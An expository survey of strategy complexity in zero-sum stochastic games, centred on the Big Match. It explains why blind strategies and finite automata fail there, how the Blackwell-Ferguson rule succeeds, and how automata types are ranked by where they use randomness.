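Play may permanently leave some states in this modified game, for example if Player 1 always chooses Bottom. Vrieze's version of the theorem still applies because it requires only that each pair of stationary strategies leads to a single set of recurring states. Vrieze also shows that if a game has the same long-run value from every starting state, the players' optimal stationary strategies for small λ are ε-optimal for the long-run average. This result does not apply to the Big Match, whose three states have values 1/2, 1 and 0.

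In these two classes, Player 1 does not need to use the history even when the valuation is uncertain. Neyman shows that Markovian strategies are enough by combining the new results with the theorems of Hoffman and Karp and of Liggett and Lippman.

### How the classes compare in general

Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2002), in *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games*, compare stationary, Markovian and unrestricted strategies for the long-run average. An optimal strategy here secures the value exactly, from every starting state. They show that each of these conditions implies the next:

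1. Player 1 has an optimal stationary strategy.
2. Player 1 has an optimal strategy of some kind, in which case there is also a Markovian one.
3. Player 1 has an ε-optimal stationary strategy for every ε > 0.
4. Player 1 has an ε-optimal Markovian strategy for every ε > 0.
5. Player 1 has an ε-optimal strategy for every ε > 0, with no limit on memory.

Condition 5 holds in every finite game, by Mertens and Neyman's theorem. None of the implications can be reversed, and all of this remains true for uniform optimality.

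Some of the implications follow from the inclusions between the classes. More surprisingly, Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze showed in *Simplifying Optimal Strategies in Stochastic Games* (1998) that an optimal strategy with unlimited memory can always be replaced by an optimal Markovian one. Their construction uses only "value-preserving" lotteries, for which the expected value of the next state is never below the value of the current one. With only these lotteries allowed, Player 1 plays in blocks, using an optimal strategy for a one-stage game, then for a two-stage game, then for a three-stage game, and so on. If an optimal strategy exists, the long blocks earn nearly the full value on average. The block in progress is always a small part of a long game, so it hardly affects the overall average.

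In the Big Match, only Bottom is sure to preserve the value, because Top against Right reduces it from 1/2 to 0. But always choosing Bottom guarantees only 0, so Player 1 has no optimal strategy. The construction also fails if Player 1 uses the ordinary optimal strategies for the one-, two- and three-stage games in turn. These leave the game open with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the chance that it is still open after six stages is 1/24. If the opponent always chooses Right, the payoff will probably be fixed at 0 by then.

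Two of the games that show why the implications cannot be reversed each differ from the Big Match by one star, once we relabel their rows and columns.

| Game | Top/Left | Top/Right | Bottom/Left | Bottom/Right | Value | What Player 1 can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star fewer | 1* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | An optimal Markovian strategy, but only ε-optimal stationary ones |
| Big Match | 1* | 0* | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | ε-optimal strategies, none of them Markovian for small ε |
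| One star more | 1* | 0* | 0 | 1* | 1 | ε-optimal stationary strategies, but no optimal strategy |

With one star fewer, playing Top against Right loses Player 1 the payoff from only that stage. If Player 1 plays Top with a small fixed probability ε, the average payoff is 1 − ε when Player 2 always chooses Right. If Player 2 keeps choosing Left, Player 1 eventually plays Top and the payoff is fixed at 1. No fixed probability guarantees exactly 1, but Player 1 can instead play Top with probability 1/n at stage n. If Player 2 always chooses Right, Player 1 then plays Top about 7.5 times on average in the first 1,000 stages, for an average payoff of about 0.993, and the average tends to 1. If Player 2 chooses Left in a fixed share of the stages, the probabilities of Top at those stages have an infinite sum, so Player 1 is certain to play Top against Left at some point.

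With one more star, the game ends unless Player 1 chooses Bottom and Player 2 chooses Left. Playing Top with a small probability ε at every stage again guarantees Player 1 a payoff of 1 − ε. Against Left, Player 1 is certain to play Top eventually and receive 1 from then on, and against Right, the payoff becomes fixed at 0 with probability only ε. But Player 2 can hold the payoff below 1 against any strategy by choosing Left as long as Player 1 is certain to choose Bottom, and switching to Right at the first stage where Top has a positive probability.

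### A game in which a clock helps

It took longer to find a game in which Markovian strategies guarantee more than stationary ones. In all the classes known until then, the best guarantees were equal. The first example appeared in Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze's *Markov strategies are better than stationary strategies* (1999). They returned to it in *Stationary Strategies in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2001). It has two states that play can leave. With the rows exchanged, so that Top is again the risky action, the payoffs are:

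| State | Player 1's action | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Top** | 1, then state 2 | 1* |
| 1 | **Bottom** | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | **Top** | 0* | 1* |
| 2 | **Bottom** | 1, then state 1 | 0 |

Every stationary strategy of Player 1 guarantees only 0. If Player 1 never plays Top in one of the states, Player 2 chooses Right there and the payoff is 0 forever. If Player 1 plays Top with positive probability in both states, Player 2 always chooses Left. Player 1 then eventually plays Top in state 1 and again in state 2, which fixes the payoff at 0.

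With a clock, Player 1 can make Top less and less likely by playing it at stage n with probability 1 minus the K-th root of n/(n + 1), which is at most 1/(Kn). Suppose play starts in state 1 and Player 2 always chooses Left. The payoff becomes fixed at 0 only if Player 1 plays Top twice in a row. The chance of this at stages n and n + 1 is at most 1/(K²n(n + 1)), and these chances add up to at most 1/K² over the whole game, which is 1% when K = 10.

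If Player 2 chooses Right in a fixed share of the stages, a single Top at any of them fixes the payoff at 1. Player 1 plays Top at stage n with probability roughly 1/(Kn), and these probabilities have an infinite sum over those stages, so a Top is certain to occur at one of them. Flesch and colleagues show that, for large enough K, the strategy guarantees Player 1 a payoff as close to 1 as desired, whatever Player 2 does. The probabilities fall slowly enough that a single Top is certain but quickly enough that two in a row are unlikely, whereas a fixed probability would make both certain.

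The 2001 paper proves that for any strategy using only the current state and a fixed number of recent stages, some stationary strategy guarantees at least as much. The proof starts with deterministic strategies. If Player 2 can predict Player 1's action, Player 1 might as well move first. The game then has perfect information, and a deterministic stationary strategy is optimal. If Player 1 randomises but uses only finitely many lotteries, the same argument works with each lottery treated as a single action. A player who recalls only a fixed number of stages has finitely many cases to distinguish, and so needs only finitely many lotteries. The result does not apply to the clock strategy, which uses a different lottery at every stage.

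Whether a player needs history also depends on the criterion. In *The Bad Match; A Total Reward Stochastic Game*, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1987) study a game whose long-run average value is 0 from every state. They use a finer criterion, the average of the running totals of the payoffs. The game's value is still 0 under this criterion, but Player 1 can guarantee no more than −1 without using the history.

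### Ignoring the state as well

A stationary strategy responds to the state, and sometimes a player would prefer one that does not. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021), in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs*, consider a game in which Player 2, the minimiser, pays a fee for changing actions. Player 2 might be an inspector who travels between dump sites or a defender who reconfigures a computer system. We can write this as a stochastic game in which the state is Player 2's previous action. Only Player 2 controls the state, so an optimal stationary strategy exists.

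With n actions, a stationary strategy has n² − n free probabilities, because it uses a separate lottery for each previous action. A static strategy, which some security applications require, uses the same lottery at every stage. It has only n − 1 free probabilities, but finding the best ones is NP-hard.

A player can sometimes ignore the state without doing any worse. Suppose Player 2 hides in one of two places at each stage and pays 1 if Player 1 searches the right one, plus a fee c for moving. If c is at most 1, Player 2 can use the static strategy of tossing a fair coin at every stage, which costs (1 + c)/2 on average. Player 1 can force the same amount by searching Player 2's previous hiding place with probability (1 + c)/2. If c is more than 1, Player 2 does best with another static strategy, which is to hide in the same place every time and pay 1 at each stage.

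The loss from using a static strategy can also be substantial. In one example, three hiding places form a circle, and Player 2 can stay or move clockwise for free but pays 2 to move anticlockwise. A stationary strategy that stays or moves clockwise with equal probability costs 1/2 per stage. A static strategy sometimes requires anticlockwise moves unless Player 2 always hides in the same place. Hiding in each place with probability 1/3 costs 1 per stage, made up of 1/3 for being found and 2/3 for moving anticlockwise, and no static strategy costs less.

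Tsodikovich and colleagues bound this loss for general payoffs and fees, and the bound is tighter when switching between two actions costs the same in both directions. They also show that the value under stationary strategies is piecewise linear in the size of the fees, so Player 2 can usually keep the same optimal strategy when the fees change slightly. In a wider class of games, very simple history-independent strategies secure at least a quarter of the optimal payoff, after normalisation.

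### Counting without a clock

Without a clock, Player 1 has to use memory to count the stages. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2012), in *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games*, measure how much memory this takes in games where the players move one at a time and Player 1 tries to reach a target within T moves. In a game with n states, a counter of at most log log(1/ε) + n + 1 bits (logarithms to base 2) is enough for ε-optimal play, and some games need a number of bits of this order.

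The bound does not depend on T. These games have optimal stationary strategies when there is no time limit, and such a strategy is also ε-optimal with time limit T if T is at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ log(1/ε). Player 1 therefore needs to count only when T is smaller. For ten states and an error of about 1/1,000, the threshold is roughly 20,000 moves, which a 15-bit counter can reach. Exactly optimal play can be much more complicated. In some one-player games, every optimal strategy is periodic, with a period that grows faster than any power of n.

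### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, a stationary strategy can be nearly optimal from one starting state and poor from another. In the Big Match with a state for every integer, for example, Player 1 has a nearly optimal stationary strategy for each starting state, but no single stationary strategy is nearly optimal from all of them. Kiefer and colleagues show that with one bit of public memory, a single strategy can be nearly optimal from every state. Their result holds for every game with countably many states where Player 1 tries to reach a target and both players have finitely many actions in each state.

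The result fails if Player 2 can have infinitely many actions. Kiefer and colleagues construct a game in which the players move one at a time, Player 1 never has more than two options, and Player 1 can reach the target with probability 1 from every state. Yet if Player 1 uses only a clock and finite private memory, Player 2 can make the probability of reaching the target arbitrarily small.

With finitely many actions, Player 1 can set a time limit in advance for reaching the target and still come within ε of the value, whatever Player 2 does. This can fail with infinitely many actions, because Player 2 may be able to choose among paths to the target of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. Player 1 is then certain to reach the target, but cannot put any limit on how long it will take.

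## Why do a clock, blindness and a finite automaton each fail in the Big Match?

In the long-run Big Match, Player 1 cannot guarantee more than 0 while ignoring Player 2's past actions, or while remembering them only through a finite automaton. Hansen and colleagues call such strategies worthless in their paper on the clock and the bit of memory, since 0 is the lowest payoff in the game. Player 1 can come close to 1/2 by keeping an unbounded count of Player 2's Lefts and Rights.

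### Blind and Markovian strategies

When Player 1 knows the length of the game, the solution is to spread the chance of playing Top evenly over the stages, but a probability can't be spread evenly over infinitely many stages. If Player 1 ignores Player 2's actions, nearly all the chance of ever playing Top falls within some finite number of initial stages, and Player 2 can play Right until those stages are over.

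In the Big Match, every blind strategy gives the same payoffs as some Markovian one, so we can describe it by the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … of playing Top at each stage if play is still open. These determine the probability qₜ that Player 1 first plays Top at stage t. Player 2 cannot influence these qₜ but can calculate them in advance. They add up to at most 1, so for any ε > 0 there is a stage N after which they add up to less than ε.

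Player 2 plays Right up to stage N and Left at every later stage. Three things can happen:

- Player 1 plays Top by stage N. It meets Right, and Player 1 receives 0 from then on.
- Player 1 first plays Top after stage N. It meets Left, and Player 1 receives 1 from then on. This has probability less than ε.
- Player 1 never plays Top and receives 0 at every stage after N.

The expected long-run average is therefore less than ε. In a game of n stages, the first N stages add at most N/n to the average, which is negligible when n is large. The same reply works for small discount rates, since the first N stages have total weight at most λN. Player 2 has to change columns at a particular stage, which a stationary opponent cannot do.

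Suppose, for example, that Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/(t + 1)² at stage t, so 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that Player 1 has not yet played Top after N stages is (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)), which falls towards 1/2. It is 0.51 after 49 stages, so the probability that the first Top comes later than that is only 0.01. Now suppose Player 2 plays Right for 49 stages and Left afterwards. With probability 0.49, Player 1 plays Top during the first 49 stages and then gets 0 for ever. With probability 0.01, Player 1 first plays Top later and then gets 1 for ever. With probability 0.50, Player 1 never plays Top and gets 0 at every stage after the 49th. The expected long-run average payoff is therefore 0.01, and the expected average over 10,000 stages is less than 0.015.

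Player 1 might let the probabilities of playing Top fall more slowly, to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The probability that Player 1 has not played Top after N stages is then 1/(N + 1), so Player 1 is certain to play it eventually. Player 2 can play Right for ever and does not need to switch.

*Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) uses these two cases to prove a stronger result. It considers a game with the same four outcomes in which Player 1 only has to receive a 1 infinitely often. This is an easier task than in the long-run Big Match, where a play with only finitely many 1s has an average of 0. The easier game has value 1, but against any Markovian strategy, Player 2 can make Player 1's probability of success as small as desired.

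Thuijsman and Vrieze credit Blackwell and Ferguson, who first solved the game, with showing that Player 1 has no ε-optimal strategy that ignores history.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton can respond to Player 2's actions, so Player 2 may not be able to defeat it just by switching from Right to Left. For example, an automaton could have two memory states, Calm and Alarmed. In Calm it plays Bottom, and after each Left it moves to Alarmed with probability 1/10. In Alarmed it plays Top. If Player 2 always plays Right, Player 1 receives 1 at every stage. If Player 2 ever switches to Left for good, the automaton plays Top against Left after about ten stages, and Player 1 receives 1 for ever.

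Player 2 can defeat this automaton by provoking a false alarm. Player 2 plays Left with probability 1/100 at each stage and Right otherwise. At each stage in Calm, the automaton then has a 1/1,000 chance of becoming alarmed, so the alarm takes about 1,000 stages on average. Player 1 receives 1 at nearly every stage until then, but when the automaton plays Top, Player 2 plays Right with probability 0.99. Player 1's expected average is about 0.02 over 100,000 stages and 0.01 in the long run.

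The general proof also relies on false alarms. Kiefer and colleagues give it for the game in which Player 1 needs infinitely many 1s, and its steps carry over to the Big Match. Let the automaton have k memory states, with updates that may be random. Call a memory state silent if the automaton can never play Top again after reaching it, whatever Player 2 does.

1. From any memory state that is not silent, there is a possible course of play that leads to Top within k stages. The shortest such course never repeats a memory state.
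2. Let Player 2 play Left with probability ε and Right with probability 1 − ε at each stage. Since both columns have positive probability, any of these courses can occur. Each memory state that is not silent therefore has a positive chance of leading to Top within k stages. Let δ be the smallest of these chances.
3. Divide the game into blocks of k stages. If play is open at the start of a block and the memory state is not silent, the automaton plays Top during the block with probability at least δ. After j blocks, the probability that play is still open and the memory state is still not silent is at most (1 − δ)ʲ. Player 2 continues in the same way until this is less than ε.
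4. From then on, Player 2 always plays Left.

During steps 2 and 3, the automaton plays Top against Left with probability at most ε, because Player 2 draws the column without knowing Player 1's choice at that stage. The probability that the automaton can still play Top when Player 2 changes to Left is less than ε. Otherwise, either the automaton has already played Top against Right or it will play Bottom against Left forever, so Player 1 receives 0 at every later stage. The expected long-run average payoff is therefore less than 2ε.

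Step 2 of the proof needs finitely many memory states so that there is a smallest positive chance. Infinitely many positive chances can come arbitrarily close to 0, leaving no δ that works for all of them. Step 3 uses the same δ for every block, which is possible because the automaton's rules do not change over time. The argument therefore does not cover finite memory combined with a clock.

Player 1 gains nothing by hiding the memory state, since Player 2's reply does not depend on it. Choosing an automaton by lottery before play does not help either, as Hansen and colleagues note. For each automaton in the lottery, the probability in step 3 tends to 0 as Player 2 waits longer, and so does its average over the lottery. Player 2 can therefore wait long enough to make this probability small for all but a small share of the automata.

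Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký state in *The Big Match in Small Space* (2016) that no Markovian strategy or finite automaton is ε-optimal in the Big Match for ε below 1/2. The usual references are textbooks. Grand-Clément and Vieille cite *Repeated Games* by Mertens, Sorin and Zamir, and Hansen and colleagues cite Sorin's *A First Course on Zero Sum Repeated Games* (2002) for the result on automata.

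### Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy

Blackwell and Ferguson's solution, in the form Renault gives it, uses the difference m between the number of past Rights and the number of past Lefts. Player 1 chooses a positive integer M before play and, as long as play is open, plays Top with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

When m is high, Player 1 has received many more 1s than 0s and has little reason to risk playing Top. When m is low, Player 1 has received many 0s, but Player 2 has also often played Left, the column against which Top wins. The rule then makes Top more likely, so Player 2 cannot keep playing Left for long. If m falls to −M, Player 1 plays Top for certain, so m never falls lower while play is open.

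With M = 3, suppose Player 2 plays Right once and then Left four times. The rule gives these probabilities:

| Stage | m before the stage | Chance of Top if play is open | Player 2's action | Chance that the first Top comes now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/16 | Right | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/25 | Left | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/16 | Left | 0.056 |
| 4 | −1 | 1/9 | Left | 0.094 |
| 5 | −2 | 1/4 | Left | 0.188 |
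| 6 | −3 | 1 | Left or Right | 0.563 |

If Player 2 plays Left again at stage 6, Player 1 loses only if the first Top came at stage 1, so Player 1 gets a permanent 1 with probability 15/16. If Player 2 plays Right at stage 6, Player 1 gets a permanent 1 only if the first Top came in stages 2 to 5, which has probability 3/8. The rule guarantees exactly this amount in the long run when M = 3.

Renault proves that in a game of n stages, whatever Player 2 does, Player 1's expected average is at least

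M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n).

The first term is 1/(2(M + 1)) below 1/2, so Player 1 can get as close to 1/2 as desired by choosing a large M. But a larger M makes Player 1 slower to respond to a run of Lefts, and the guarantee takes longer to apply.

| M | Chance of Top at stage 1 | Long-run guarantee | Stages needed to guarantee within 0.01 of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 4 | 1/25 | 0.40 | 200 |
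| 9 | 1/100 | 0.45 | 450 |
| 49 | 1/2,500 | 0.49 | 2,450 |

The rule does well against the replies that defeat the simpler strategies. Take M = 1 and suppose Player 2 plays Right for 49 stages. The chances of Top are then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, as in the Markovian strategy above, and with probability 0.51 Player 1 has still not played Top after those stages. When Player 2 then switches to Left, m falls and Top becomes more likely until it is certain at stage 100. Player 1 therefore gets a permanent 1 with probability 0.51, compared with 0.01 for the Markovian strategy.

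Player 2 could instead play Left with probability 1/100 at every stage, which defeats the Calm and Alarmed automaton. The rule with M = 49 earns about 0.97 in the long run against this reply. It plays Top with lower and lower probability as Rights accumulate, so the total risk of a false alarm stays small. A finite automaton cannot keep lowering that probability indefinitely because its memory cannot hold an unlimited count.

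### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assigns Player 1 a score of 1/2 until Player 1 plays Top, and from then on a score equal to the permanent payoff, 0 or 1. It first shows that the expected score is always at least g(M) = M/(2(M + 1)).

The rule depends only on the sum m + M, so after a Left Player 1 continues as if M had been one smaller, and after a Right as if M had been one larger. If Player 2 starts with Left, Player 1 wins immediately with probability 1/(M + 1)², and otherwise continues with the rule for M − 1. If this continuation is worth g(M − 1), the whole is worth

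1/(M + 1)² + (1 − 1/(M + 1)²) × g(M − 1) = g(M).

If Player 2 starts with Right, Player 1 loses immediately with the same probability, and otherwise continues with the rule for M + 1:

(1 − 1/(M + 1)²) × g(M + 1) = g(M).

With M = 3, for instance, the two sums are 1/16 + 15/16 × 1/3 and 15/16 × 2/5, and both equal 3/8. The squared term in the rule makes the two columns equally good for Player 2. Before play begins, the score is 1/2, which exceeds g(M) for every M. The two equations then show, by induction on the number of stages, that the expected score never falls below g(M), however Player 2 mixes Lefts and Rights.

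The score equals the actual payoff after Top, but not while play is open. In that phase the score is 1/2 per stage, whereas Player 1 receives 1 for each Right and 0 for each Left. Since m is never below −M, there are at most M more Lefts than Rights, so the actual total is at most M/2 less than the total score. Dividing by n gives the second term of the guarantee.

### The sunk-cost objection

Player 1 should pay attention to m, even though past payoffs are sunk costs and the remaining game is the same at every stage while play is open. A player who looks only to the future seems to need nothing more than a Markovian strategy. As Hansen and colleagues point out, one might then wrongly conclude that every strategy is worthless, because every Markovian strategy is.

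The objection holds when the players know the discount rate, because a stationary strategy is then optimal. When the length is unknown, Player 1 has no best continuation in the Big Match and must choose one that guarantees close to 1/2, then keep following it.

Suppose Player 1 adopts the rule with M = 49 but restarts it at every stage. Then m is always 0, so Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/2,500 at every stage. This strategy is stationary, and Player 2 can hold its long-run payoff to 0 by always playing Right. Choosing a larger M at each restart gives a Markovian strategy, which is also worthless.

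Restarting the rule once, at a stage fixed in advance, lowers the long-run guarantee by at most 0.01, because an open position under the rule is never worth more than 1/2 to Player 1 and a fresh start with M = 49 guarantees 0.49. Repeated restarts do harm because each one brings a new risk of playing Top against Right.

Player 1 needs the record to decide how long a game to prepare for. In the discounted game, the optimal probability of Top is λ/(1 + λ), which equals 1/(m + M + 1)² when 1/λ = (m + M + 1)² − 1. With M = 49, Player 1 begins as if the game would last about 2,500 stages. When Rights are ahead by 50, Player 1 plays as if about 10,000 stages remained, and when Lefts are ahead by 40, as if about 100 did. None of these lengths would be safe as a fixed choice. Mertens and Neyman's strategies for general stochastic games, as Renault describes them, similarly adjust a fictitious discount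 rate, which tends to fall after high payoffs and rise after low ones.

The adjustment balances the risk of a long run of 0s from continuing against the risk of a permanent 0 from stopping. Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto (2024), in *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games*, build ε-optimal strategies for absorbing games directly from these two risks. They record each stage's outcome as a pair of numbers, one for the stage payoff and one for the risk of absorption in a bad state. At each stage, Player 1 uses the running totals of both to choose an action that steers their averages towards a target. The past matters because a shortfall in either average has to be corrected later.

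Past payoffs also remain part of the average. After 10,000 Rights, a run of 100 Lefts lowers Player 1's average by only about 0.01, so Player 1 can respond slowly. Neyman shows that Player 1's guarantee depends on past payoffs continuing to count. Suppose we judge an infinite play by its averages over longer and longer windows of stages, which may begin arbitrarily late, so that earlier payoffs no longer count. Player 2 can draw a sequence in advance in which each action is Left with a small probability p. Player 1's first Top then meets Left with probability at most p. But the sequence is certain to contain runs of Lefts of every length, and if the windows coincide with such runs, Player 1 receives 0 in them unless Top has already met Left. Therefore, even with unlimited memory, no single strategy guarantees Player 1 more than 0 for every choice of windows.

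Neyman constructs a method of averaging, fixed before Player 1 chooses a strategy, under which Player 1 cannot guarantee more than 0. Player 2 cannot guarantee keeping Player 1's payoff below 1/2, so the Big Match has no value under this method.

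## Does it matter where an automaton's randomness enters?

Every finite automaton is worthless in the long-run Big Match, however it randomises. In other games, the strategies an automaton can play depend on where it randomises: in choosing the initial memory state, in choosing each action, or in updating the memory state. Main and Randour classify automata by which of these steps are random.

Each type of automaton has a three-letter name. The letters describe the initial state, the actions and the updates, in that order, with D for deterministic and R for random. A DRD automaton, for example, starts in a fixed memory state and updates by a fixed rule, but may choose its actions at random. An R allows randomness without requiring it, so every DRD automaton is also an RRD automaton. One type is at least as strong as another if, for every strategy the other can play, it can play an outcome-equivalent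 one.

### Kuhn's theorem with finite memory

DRD automata are the finite-memory version of behaviour strategies, and RDD automata are the finite-memory version of mixed strategies. An RDD automaton draws its initial memory state at random and then acts deterministically, so it is a lottery over finitely many deterministic strategies. By Kuhn's theorem, behaviour and mixed strategies are equivalent when memory is unlimited, but only one direction of this equivalence holds when memory is finite.

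A DRD automaton can toss a fair coin at every stage with only one memory state. No RDD automaton can do this, because an RDD automaton with k memory states can produce at most k action sequences against a given opponent, while endless coin tossing can produce infinitely many. Imitating even the first 20 tosses would take 2²⁰ memory states.

In the other direction, a DRD automaton can imitate any RDD automaton, but it may need far more memory. Main and Randour prove this with a game in which Player 1 draws a secret number from 1 to n before play. Player 2 may ask whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on in any order, and may eventually ask for the number itself. An RDD automaton needs n memory states, one for each number. A DRD automaton cannot draw the number in advance, because its initial memory state is fixed. It has to answer each question at random with the right probabilities, remember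 which numbers it has ruled out, and finally name one of the others. The ruled-out numbers can form any set that leaves at least one number, so the automaton needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 memory states, which is 1,023 when n = 10.

A lottery over simple strategies can also be weaker than a simple strategy that randomises during play. In Odd and Even, suppose Player 1 tosses a coin once and then, depending on the result, always hides an odd number of pebbles or always hides an even number. Against a stationary opponent, Player 1 still expects 1/2 per stage, as with a new toss at each stage. But an opponent who remembers the first stage can guess correctly at every later one. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) states more generally that in a repeated game with only stationary strategies, drawing a strategy before play has the same effect as the behaviour strategy it induces, but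 that this can fail if the opponents have memory or the game has several states.

### One small game for all eight types

Main and Randour show that all the differences between the types appear even in a game with one state, where Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom at every stage and Player 2 has no choices. A strategy is then a random sequence of Tops and Bottoms. The table gives an example for each level of strength.

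| Type | A strategy it can play | Types that cannot play it |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | Bottom at every stage | None |
| RDD | One coin toss before play, then Top for ever or Bottom for ever | DDD, DDR |
| DRD | A fair coin at every stage | DDD, RDD, DDR |
| RRD | One coin toss before play, then either Bottom for ever or a fair coin at every stage | DDD, RDD, DRD, DDR |
| DDR | Top at stage 1, with a new chance after every Top that it was the last | DDD, RDD, DRD, RRD |
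| RDR, DRR, RRR | One coin toss before play, then either Bottom for ever or the DDR strategy above | All the others |

The RRD example needs two memory states, Never and Eventually. The automaton draws one with equal probability before play and stays in it. In Never it always plays Bottom, and in Eventually it tosses a fair coin at every stage. After k Bottoms in a row, the chance that it is in Eventually is 1/(2ᵏ + 1). The chance of Top at the next stage is half of that, so it starts at 1/4 and falls to 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. Top remains possible after any run of Bottoms, but with probability 1/2 the automaton never plays it.

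A DRD automaton cannot do this. Its initial state and updates are deterministic, so the history determines its current memory state, and its chance of playing Top is one of finitely many numbers in its action rule. If it can play Top after every run of Bottoms, the smallest chance that arises after such runs is positive, so it eventually plays Top with probability 1.

The DDR example has three memory states, called Top, Wait and Never. The automaton starts in Top, where it plays Top, and it plays Bottom in the other two states. From Top it moves to Wait or Never with equal probability. From Wait it moves to Top or stays in Wait with equal probability. Once in Never, it stays there. Each time the automaton plays Top, the probability that it never plays Top again is 1/2. This is a slightly smaller version of Main and Randour's example.

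An RRD automaton cannot play this strategy. Its actions so far leave a finite set of memory states it could be in. Because updates are deterministic, each of these states leads to only one next state, so the number of possible states never grows. After any Top, there must be a later stage at which Top is again possible but at least one possible state gives it probability 0, since otherwise another Top would be certain. If the automaton plays Top at that stage, it cannot have been in that state, so the number of possible states falls. The same could happen again after every further Top, which is impossible because the number of possible states is finite.

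A DDR automaton's first action is fixed, so it cannot even play the RDD example, a single coin toss between permanent Top and permanent Bottom. DDR is therefore neither stronger nor weaker than RDD, DRD or RRD.

Random updates together with either a random initial state or random actions are enough for full strength. The last strategy in the table shows how random actions can replace a random initial state. An RDR automaton can implement this strategy with three memory states, Top, Wait and Never, starting in Top or Never with equal probability. A DRR automaton can start in a fourth memory state, where it plays Top or Bottom with equal probability. After Top it moves to Wait or Never with equal probability, and after Bottom it moves to Never. In general, one extra memory state is enough to replace a random start.

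To replace random actions, the automaton can store its next action in its memory state, as in the earlier construction for blind strategies. If the game has several states, it must store an action for each of them. With three game states and three actions, there are 27 ways to assign an action to each state, but Main and Randour show that at most seven are needed for each memory state. They use a single random number between 0 and 1 to choose the actions for all the game states. This makes the actions in different states correlated, which doesn't matter because the player uses only one of them before drawing again.

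The resulting order, with stronger types higher up, is:

```
    RRR = DRR = RDR
     |           |
    RRD          |
     |           |
    DRD         DDR
     |           |
    RDD          |
     |           |
     +--- DDD ---+
```

The letters describe how an automaton works, and an automaton of another type may play the same strategy. For example, the Calm and Alarmed automaton for the Big Match randomises only in its updates. A DRD automaton can play the same strategy by remembering Player 2's last action and playing Top with probability 1/10 after a Left. The two automata are equivalent because Player 1's next action always reveals the result of the random update.

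Random updates add more to what an automaton can do when their results stay hidden for longer. In an earlier version of their paper, Main and Randour use a game in which Player 2 can move any number of times before giving Player 1 a turn. Player 1's automaton starts in one memory state and, after each of Player 2's moves, switches permanently to another with probability 1/2. After k moves, the probability that it is still in the first state is 1/2ᵏ, so the probabilities for its next action can take infinitely many values. With deterministic updates, the probability of each memory state is always a sum of some of the initial probabilities, so it can take only finitely many values.

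### What the player sees, and what is at stake

Cristau, David and Horn (2010), in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, show that the Never and Eventually automaton is useful in the snowball game. Player 1 has one snowball, and Player 2 is hiding and can run at any stage. Player 1 wins by throwing at the moment Player 2 runs, or if Player 1 never throws and Player 2 never runs. Player 1 loses by throwing while Player 2 hides or by holding the snowball when Player 2 runs. Player 2 can win with probability at least 1 − ε by running with probability ε at each stage. The remaining question is whether Player 1 has a strategy with a positive chance of winning against every strategy of Player 2.

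No DRD automaton achieves this. If there is a stage at which Player 1 is sure not to throw, Player 2 can hide until that stage and then run. If there is no such stage, Player 1 is certain to throw eventually, so Player 2 can hide for ever. With the Never and Eventually automaton, where Top means throwing, a Player 2 who never runs loses with probability 1/2. A Player 2 who does run may be hit, because Player 1 could be in Eventually and throw at that stage. Cristau and colleagues extend this to every finite game in which the players move simultaneously and Player 1 tries to avoid a bad state for ever. If Player 1 has any strategy with a positive chance of success against every strategy of Player 2, then some automaton with two memory states and random updates has one too.

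The types have the same order in one-player and two-player turn-based games on finite graphs, with or without chance moves. Main and Randour extend this result to games with more players and to games where players cannot observe everything, as long as Player 1 observes its own actions.

If those actions are hidden, the order changes. In another game from Cristau and colleagues, play proceeds in pairs of moves, and Player 1 sees neither the states nor any actions. If the players' first moves match, Player 1 wins by repeating the action and loses by changing it. If they do not match, a new pair begins. With a behaviour strategy, Player 1's second action cannot depend on the first, so Player 1 wins with probability at most 1/2. With a mixed strategy, Player 1 can toss a separate coin for each pair before play begins to choose which action to repeat, and wins with probability 1.

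With enough memory, an RDD automaton can win with probability as close to 1 as desired, so RDD automata do better here than DRD ones. An automaton with random updates needs only four memory states to win with probability 1, because it can toss a new coin for each pair and remember the result until the second move.

The advantage is reversed if Player 1 does not notice that time is passing. Cristau and colleagues describe a driver who must choose "stay" at one point and "leave" at another, but cannot tell the two apart. Every deterministic plan makes the same choice at both points and fails, so choosing one of these plans at random in advance fails too. Tossing a fair coin at each point succeeds with probability 1/4.

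The order ranks types of automata by the strategies they can play, but a stronger type does not always get a higher payoff. In a game of perfect information with a long-run average payoff, a DDD automaton with one memory state is already optimal. In the Big Match, random updates and private memory matter only when Player 1 has a clock.

### From one player to two

Randomness also limits a common method for finding how much memory a game requires. For turn-based games on finite graphs, the method "lifts" results from one-player games, in which the other player never has a choice, to two-player games. Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka proved in 2005 that if each player has an optimal deterministic stationary strategy in every one-player game with a given payoff rule, then both have one in every two-player game with that rule.

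Patricia Bouyer and colleagues extended the theorem to deterministic strategies with memory, and their *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (2021) covers games with chance moves. If one memory structure is enough for Player 1 in every one-player game, and another is enough for Player 2, then both players can play optimally in two-player games with the two structures combined.

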